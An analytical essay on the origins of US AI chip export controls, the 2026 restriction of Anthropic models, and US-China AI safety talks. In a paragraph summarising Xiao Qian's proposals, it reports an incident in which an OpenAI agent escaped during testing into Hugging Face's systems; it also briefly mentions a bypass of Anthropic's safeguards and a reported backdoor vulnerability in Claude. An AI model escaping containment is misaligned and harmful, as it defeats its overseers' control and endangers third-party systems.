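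Sullivan described computing as a source of scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernization. He also wanted to stop competitors from using American technology against the United States or their own people. He praised the chip restrictions on Russia, saying they had forced the country to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries". He did not mention accidents, misuse by terrorists or AI that its developers cannot control.

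Two weeks later Chhabra, then the NSC's senior director for technology, repeated the point at an event recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said the government needed to "extend absolute advantage" in some critical technologies. He said it restricted technologies that were central to a field and hard for a rival to copy or buy elsewhere. These criteria assess whether a control will preserve a lead, not how dangerous a technology is.

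The speeches are better evidence of purpose than the preambles, because Sullivan and Chhabra did not have to fit their reasons to the 2018 export control law. They could have mentioned catastrophic risk, but may have had private reasons to leave it out, since few politicians discussed the subject in 2022.

The Carnegie Endowment gives a technical explanation for the new goal. Officials expected that a buyer would soon be able to match the computing power of newer chips by combining many older ones. A two-generation lead in each chip would then no longer guarantee a lead in AI. This explains why the old margin seemed too small, but not how large a lead would be enough.

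### Kendler's remarks on the October 2023 rules

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who had signed the first rule, held a briefing on November 6, 2023 about the rules BIS had issued in October. She said that experts from civil society, industry and government had been working to understand which technologies the United States needed to restrict, according to an edited transcript in the trade newsletter WTTL.

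She said this work was meant to keep China from gaining "dangerous absolute capabilities" through future AI models and to maintain "a relative AI advantage over China for military ...".

The United States could achieve one of these aims without the other, widening its relative advantage even as Chinese models became dangerous in absolute terms. Safety advocates worry mainly about absolute capabilities, and Kendler's phrase resembles their language, but she applied it only to China.

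Kendler's remarks are the clearest official acknowledgment that outside experts contributed to the controls, but they are weak evidence that safety advocates did. "Civil society" can include human rights groups and defense think tanks, and she named no organization and no proposal that BIS had adopted. She also said that "our policy intent has not changed at all" since 2022. If so, whoever helped in 2023 was refining a policy whose purpose others had already set. But Kendler had a reason to stress continuity, because exporters dislike rules whose aims keep changing.

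Elsewhere in the briefing, according to WTTL's transcript, Kendler credited a technical advisory committee with helping BIS define total processing performance more precisely. She also asked the public for ways to put hard limits on how many chips a buyer can network together, so that the chips could not train large models with abilities such as weapons modeling. A safety researcher might well have answered that request. President Biden's new executive order on AI would have the Commerce Department collect information about large training runs, but Kendler called that work "unrelated" to BIS's questions about cloud computing, though on the same general topic.

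### The diffusion rule and later accounts

Safety reasoning had more influence on the diffusion rule of January 2025. Buchanan, one of the former CSET researchers, helped design it, according to *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026). In the preamble, BIS cited the need for time for "safety mitigations" as one reason for delay, much as safety advocates do. A former official told the Carnegie Endowment that keeping large chip clusters in trusted countries was like building "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

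By then, officials had also taken up ideas that safety researchers had discussed for years. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, many people in Washington came to expect that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage". The Cairo Review points out that Bostrom had raised the idea of such an advantage long before, when he discussed whether developers should work openly or in secret. He was not writing about competition between the United States and China, and officials used his concept to support a different aim.

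Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the diffusion rule, told The Wire China that the reason for it was concern about American technology being diverted to China. He said Democrats and Republicans agreed at the end of 2024 that this was the biggest risk.

Public comments on the rule are not evidence that advocates shaped its original text. BIS did not have to ask for comments before publishing the rule, so the comments could have affected only a revision, and BIS dropped the rule without revising it. Anthropic asked the government to keep strict controls on chips for China in a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, but that was also too late to have influenced the Biden administration.

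Officials spoke more bluntly in private. As Biden left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with his senior staff had come back to China. The staff were concerned about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they explained each move, including the export controls, as a way to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". This is the reporters' paraphrase of several officials, so it is poor evidence about any one person, but it agrees with Sullivan's speech.

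Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, went further in 2025, telling The Wire China that the military reason for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real aim was economic competition. Chinese ministries say almost exactly the same thing. But Ball joined the government only under Trump, so he was interpreting the 2022 decision as an outsider.

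Anthropic later hired both Buchanan and Chhabra. These jobs began in 2025 and cannot have influenced a 2022 rule, though a critic could take them as proof that the company and the officials behind the controls had been on one side all along. Chhabra's later explanation of why Anthropic supports export controls, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, is more revealing. He did not want data centers in China to run on American hardware, whether they used it to catch up with the best models or "to compete with U.S. companies".

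### Whether Anthropic's warnings led to the June 2026 order

After a June 2026 order cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, some critics thought Anthropic's own statements had led the government to restrict it. Kahn reports that an administration official told Politico that a company cannot "tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay out. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote that Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". The digital rights group EFF opposed the controls but thought Anthropic had added to public anxiety by first describing Mythos as too dangerous to release.

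The Financial Times tried to measure how much Anthropic talked about danger compared with OpenAI. According to Digital Today, which relays the results from Ars Technica, the newspaper counted terms related to risk, regulation and safety in official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026 by Anthropic and Amodei, and by OpenAI and Altman.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
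| "Risk" | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
| "Vulnerability" | 128 | 10 | 13 to 1 |
| "Safeguard" | 121 | 33 | 4 to 1 |
| All counted terms, per 1,000 words | 5 | 0.6 | 8 to 1 |

The gap is too large to be an accident of wording, and it supports the claim that Anthropic talks about danger far more than its main rival does. It is weaker evidence of alarm, because a company that sells a model for finding software flaws will write "vulnerability" often, and "safeguard" usually appears in reassurances. The first three rows also depend on how much each company published. Digital Today does not give the full list of terms or the date the count ended. If the newspaper included statements made after June 12, it counted some of Anthropic's replies to the order as earlier warnings.

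Even a perfect count of the terms could not show that officials acted because of them. The government's treatment of OpenAI is a better test. According to Kahn, OpenAI announced on June 26 that it was withholding the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI had used the counted terms about an eighth as often as Anthropic, so a company did not have to issue frequent warnings for the government to restrict its model. Anthropic's description of Mythos may still have made officials more nervous about all models of that strength.

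The two companies also responded differently. According to Politico, as summarized by Kahn, the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei refused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him it was "a bad decision". OpenAI did what the government asked and received no order. This difference explains the legal form of the restriction better than the word count does. OpenAI, though, had already seen what happened to a company that refused.

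Political hostility may also have mattered. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" in April, and Kahn argues that Anthropic angered the administration by hiring Biden officials and declining to flatter Trump. OpenAI's president, by contrast, was the largest donor to a pro-Trump political committee. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the government had acted, reluctantly, because trusted partners had shown ways around the safeguards and Anthropic had played this down. More than 100 independent security experts disagreed in an open letter, arguing that the bypass revealed only capabilities that other models already had.

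If the warnings did contribute, Anthropic, a safety advocate, influenced an export control that it opposed, though that would not make it an author of the order. Such influence would be evidence against the idea that safety language is only rhetoric, because officials would have acted on it.

### Influence on design and influence on purpose

An expert can shape how a rule works without shaping why the government wants it. For example, a chemist can influence the equipment customs officers use to detect explosives without influencing whether they are looking for terrorists or unlicensed fireworks.

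Outside researchers clearly influenced the design of the chip controls by showing where the supply chain was narrow and arguing that computing power determines how capable AI becomes. Chipmaking equipment companies also persuaded many officials to prefer targeted limits, and government agencies fought over the details. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, an earlier model for the Chinese market. Three other agencies and the White House rejected this, one person told The Wire China. The Treasury had also resisted strict controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment, because it expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep the country dependent on American technology.

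The evidence that safety advocates influenced the purpose of the controls is much weaker. The best examples are Kendler's phrase "dangerous absolute capabilities" and the diffusion rule's passage on safety mitigations, and both came after the main decision. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of 25 texts, found that American scientific and technical groups mostly described AI as a danger to humanity, while government texts tended to frame it in terms of national security. If advocates had set the purpose of the controls, officials would probably have used more of the advocates' language about humanity to explain them.

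This strengthens the pretext claim, but only against people who say the controls began as a safety measure. The claim does not apply to an advocate who helped design the controls and hoped for a safety benefit that officials did not have in mind.

### Records that would settle the question

Most of the evidence consists of speeches, career histories and interviews given years later, often anonymously. The government holds better records:

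- The NSC's technology strategy paper from the summer of 2021 should state what the controls were for. If it lists misuse or loss of control beside military rivalry, safety concern helped to set the purpose from the start.
- Notes of the informal conversations with AI companies would show who took part, whether they asked for controls on China and what reasons they gave.
- Drafts of the 2022, 2023 and 2025 rules, with the agencies' comments, would show whether an outsider's proposal changed a threshold, a stated reason or neither.
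- The technical assessment behind the June 2026 order, and the messages exchanged before it, would show whether officials cited the bypass, Amodei's refusal or Anthropic's own warnings.

The 2021 paper would be the most valuable of these for understanding the chip controls, because officials wrote it for one another before they had to defend a rule in public.

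## Whether calling the controls "AI safety" harms cooperation

Safety advocates seem to have had little influence on officials' reasons for adopting the chip controls, but some still describe the controls as AI safety work, even to Chinese colleagues. In "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", the analyst Zilan Qian argues that this label holds back efforts to make AI safer in China and elsewhere. "Export Controls Are AI Safety", a reply, defends the label but accepts much of her criticism.

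The export controls could damage cooperation whatever people call them, and calling them "AI safety" could damage it further. Most of the evidence is about the controls rather than the label.

### Qian's objection and the reply

As the reply restates it, Qian's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Export controls are not AI safety, but Americans treat them as if they were.
2. American researchers therefore share their work on controls with Chinese colleagues, or simply assume that the colleagues support it. Qian gives anecdotes of this and asks why anyone would so naturally expect a person from China to help.
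3. People judge the controls from their own position. In her words, "your butt decides your head".
4. Americans who overlook this offend the people they hope to persuade. A country that the United States is trying to contain also has less reason to take American advice on safety.

Suppose an American researcher describes a new way to catch chip smugglers to a colleague from Shanghai as work to prevent human extinction. The colleague may share that fear, but can also see that the method would take chips away from friends' labs in China. If the American doesn't seem to notice this, the colleague may wonder what other aims the word "safety" covers.

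In the reply, someone who works on export controls agrees that such behavior is foolish but blames a mistake in reasoning. Some American researchers reason that everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe and that export controls make one less likely, so everyone should support the controls. According to the reply, they forget that support also depends on who keeps the chips.

The author also blames the mixed motives of the controls' supporters, which make it easy for outsiders to conclude that the policy is only about national security.

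The author would extend "AI safety" to harms that users cause, such as human rights abuses. The label would then fit the controls better, but Qian's problem would get worse. The author hopes the controls will hinder mass surveillance and the protection of authoritarian regimes. If "safety" included those aims, a Chinese official who agreed to cooperate on AI safety would seem to accept an accusation against his government.

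The reply also argues that the United States can restrict chips and still engage with China, because different organizations usually do the two jobs. The US government and RAND, a policy research organization, work on controls. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, work on engagement, so a Chinese expert who distrusts RAND can still trust METR.

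The author compares this with nuclear policy, in which governments try to stop the spread of weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste, and ranks controls with engagement first, controls alone second, and engagement alone last. But the nuclear comparison leaves out the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounced nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. BIS's rules give a Chinese company no right to advanced chips, whatever it promises about how it will use them.

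The author expects the controls to hinder engagement slightly, but doubts that China needs much foreign persuasion. Chinese laboratories do some safety work themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, according to the notes to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive. Concordia's staff also contributed to a report that evaluated more than 20 models for seven kinds of risk.

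### How to test the effect of the label

The two authors agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Neither thinks Americans should expect Chinese researchers to help with export controls, and both think controls that stop Chinese companies from developing frontier models hamper engagement unnecessarily. The reply calls Qian's advice to researchers "fantastic" and adds that people who design controls on China should learn about the country as well as chips, live there if they can, and listen more than they speak.

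Their remaining disagreement is partly about what "AI safety" means. Export controls that work can count as AI safety if the term covers anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, but not if it means a project that people in every country can share.

Evidence could show how the term "AI safety" affects listeners, though not which definition is correct. A researcher could describe the same chip control to two groups of Chinese scientists, calling it an AI safety measure to one and a national security measure to the other, and ask who would join an American project to test models. If Qian is right about the label, the scientists who heard "safety" should be less willing. If both groups were equally reluctant, the label would not be the problem. Another test, based on the reply's point about separate organizations, is whether Chinese experts work more readily with METR than with a group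 that promotes controls.

The experiment would be hard to run in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote about the merger of safety and security in the spring. In a further article, published in English in Foreign Policy on August 31, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she writes that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on "AI security". The Chinese translation on her center's website uses the same phrase for "AI security" and "AI safety". An American who switches from calling the controls "safety" to calling them "security" may therefore sound no different in translation. Naming the danger, such as military use or biological weapons, would be clearer.

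Sharing the word "safety" can also make people too confident that they agree. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and urges caution about this belief. Such misunderstandings would remain even if nobody called export controls a safety measure.

### Contact while the controls tightened

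Chinese experts continued to take part in international work on AI safety after October 2022. Leading figures from China's AI community attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024.

In February 2025, a month after BIS published the diffusion rule, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA's origins to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. The association's experts include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew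 Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test frontier models itself, though some of its members have. Singer and colleagues think that its experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government probably supports them mostly because it wants a part in global discussions. This makes CnAISDA weaker evidence of trust, since a government that resents American controls may have even more reason to send experts to Paris, where other countries can see China taking part.

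The same study gives three reasons why CnAISDA may find it hard to work with the United States: doubt about the future of the American institute, the Trump administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities over its dangers, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. The chip controls could be part of the third, but they have little to do with the first two.

The Cairo Review essay, whose author attended the closed-door Paris meeting where CnAISDA debuted, blames American policy much more directly. It argues that the US approach to China has blocked progress toward an international safety regime, because no rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that an AI race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

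The word "blocked" is too strong for contact between experts, since the author attended the Paris meeting. When the essay appeared in 2025, the word was more accurate for governments, which had held no official talks on AI since May 2024.

### Xiao Qian's proposals for new talks

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In her August article, Xiao proposed subjects for them, using the three types of danger in the International AI Safety Report:

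- **Misuse by groups other than governments.** Xiao considers this the most promising subject. The two governments could list types of infrastructure that need protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyber activities, and cooperate against terrorists and fraudsters who use AI.
- **Malfunctions of advanced systems.** A joint technical group could meet regularly to compare methods for testing models and reporting incidents.
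- **Wider effects on society.** The governments could work together on protecting children and on AI's effects on jobs and education. She thinks this may be the least politically sensitive subject.

She would start with a named emergency contact in the relevant agencies of each government. If an AI system fails and disrupts another country's infrastructure, that country may mistake the accident for an attack and have little time to check. She argues for cooperation by citing a reported incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

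None of these proposals requires the United States to drop its chip controls. Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. She writes that the main obstacles are political, not technical. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks, but it keeps "expanding sanctions, export controls, and other restrictive measures".

Xiao also describes causes of mistrust other than export controls. American officials threatened sanctions over distillation and restricted imports of Chinese robots and power inverters. A Chinese government database reported a "backdoor vulnerability" in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. She also criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which let the United States propose many of the subjects.

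### The talks of September and November 2026

Before the talks began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks, as Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop*. On September 20, he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, Stanciuc adds, although Beijing had wanted to reopen them more consistently than any other issue. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*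 (2026), while Li said the talks had been "not bad".

Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed during Xi's state visit to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. BIS also uses that term in its November rule on remote access, so American officials now use the same name for the technology they discuss with China and the technology they restrict.

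Excluding chip controls kept the talks away from a dispute they were unlikely to settle. This resembles the separation that the reply to Qian recommends, but the same people still handled both subjects. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the session took place under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and his department also helped write the remote-access rule, according to BIS. Chinese negotiators therefore had to discuss shared AI risks with an official who was also involved in the restrictions.

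The separation is incomplete in China too. CnAISDA's members include CCID, the industrial think tank that translated the diffusion rule for Chinese government departments. CCID also coordinates the China Semiconductor Industry Association, so the controls directly affect companies it works with.

Both governments then did what Xiao had advised against. China proposed its own export controls on AI technology on October 16, and the American rule on remote access took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi still called for cooperation on AI before the meeting.

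Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement addresses part of the danger BIS cited in its first chip rule. But the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts told CNA that the new chip restrictions could strain relations after the summit (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

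American reluctance was an obstacle as well as Chinese distrust. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports a November 10 speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would go further than an alert channel.

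### What the timing can show

| Period | US controls | Contact on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | BIS tightens the chip thresholds | Chinese experts attend the Bletchley summit |
| May 2024 | The rules of 2022 and 2023 remain in force | The two governments hold official talks |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | BIS restricts memory chips and publishes the diffusion rule | Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA |
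| January to May 2026 | BIS eases its policy on the H200 | Trump and Xi agree to open talks |
| July 2026 | US officials threaten sanctions over distillation | Xi makes AI safety one of four main themes of a speech in Shanghai |
| September 2026 | Greer keeps chip controls out of the talks | The dialogue begins, and the leaders agree on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | Trump and Xi agree on "minimum guardrails" |

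Chip controls do not make cooperation impossible, but they may have reduced it. Without them, the US and Chinese governments might have met every few months, instead of letting 28 months pass between meetings in May 2024 and September 2026. Nobody can know for sure, because the same years can't be observed without the controls.

That gap is some evidence that controls harm cooperation. BIS tightened them several times in the gap's first year, and the leaders agreed to new talks only after BIS had eased its policy on the H200. But Trump also replaced Biden in that time, and his administration at first showed less interest in safety, which could explain the gap just as well.

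Progress in AI makes the record harder to interpret. More capable models give Washington a reason to restrict chips and both governments a reason to talk. Restrictions and talks can therefore increase together even if each new restriction makes the talks less productive.

The number of meetings is also a poor measure of what they achieve. Neither government gives up much by setting up an alert channel. Joint testing of frontier models or limits on training would require far more trust, so any damage from the controls would probably appear first in those areas.

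### Distrust of the controls and distrust of the word

Statements by Chinese experts are more direct evidence about trust than a list of meetings. Xiao wants cooperation on safety and names export controls as an obstacle to it. In August, she called for fewer "narratives that frame every AI development" as part of a strategic rivalry, and for both governments to match their actions to their stated aims. Americans could stop using the word "safety" for the controls without doing either. Her complaint there differs from Qian's because she does not object to Americans calling the controls a safety measure. Her earlier article, about safety rhetoric merging with national security, is closer to Qian's concern.

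Xiao also writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet directly. She proposes meeting online or in third countries, where experts could disagree openly without worrying that taking part would make future travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Giving the controls a better name would not remove that worry.

An article from Xiao's center, Tsinghua CISS, is more hopeful. It says unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts continue, and calls AI safety "one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible". If that is right, attaching a disputed trade restriction to AI safety puts those discussions at risk, which is a good reason to take Qian's warning seriously even without proof of harm. Advocates can make the same case for the controls without calling them "AI safety".

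Chinese reactions to Amodei are mixed. Some Chinese engineers criticized his January 2025 essay on export controls for taking sides. A year later, he published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI that also describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that the influential WeChat account AI Era summarized the essay faithfully the next day and called him "gentle and elegant". This suggests that a Chinese publication can take a warning about AI seriously even when it comes from a prominent supporter of chip controls.

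One friendly summary does not show what its readers thought, and most of them are not the officials and laboratory heads who would have to cooperate. It is also a poor test of the "AI safety" label, because Amodei openly argues for chip controls as a way to keep China's government from gaining power. The reaction to him does not show how Chinese readers would respond if told that the controls were for everyone's safety, including their own.
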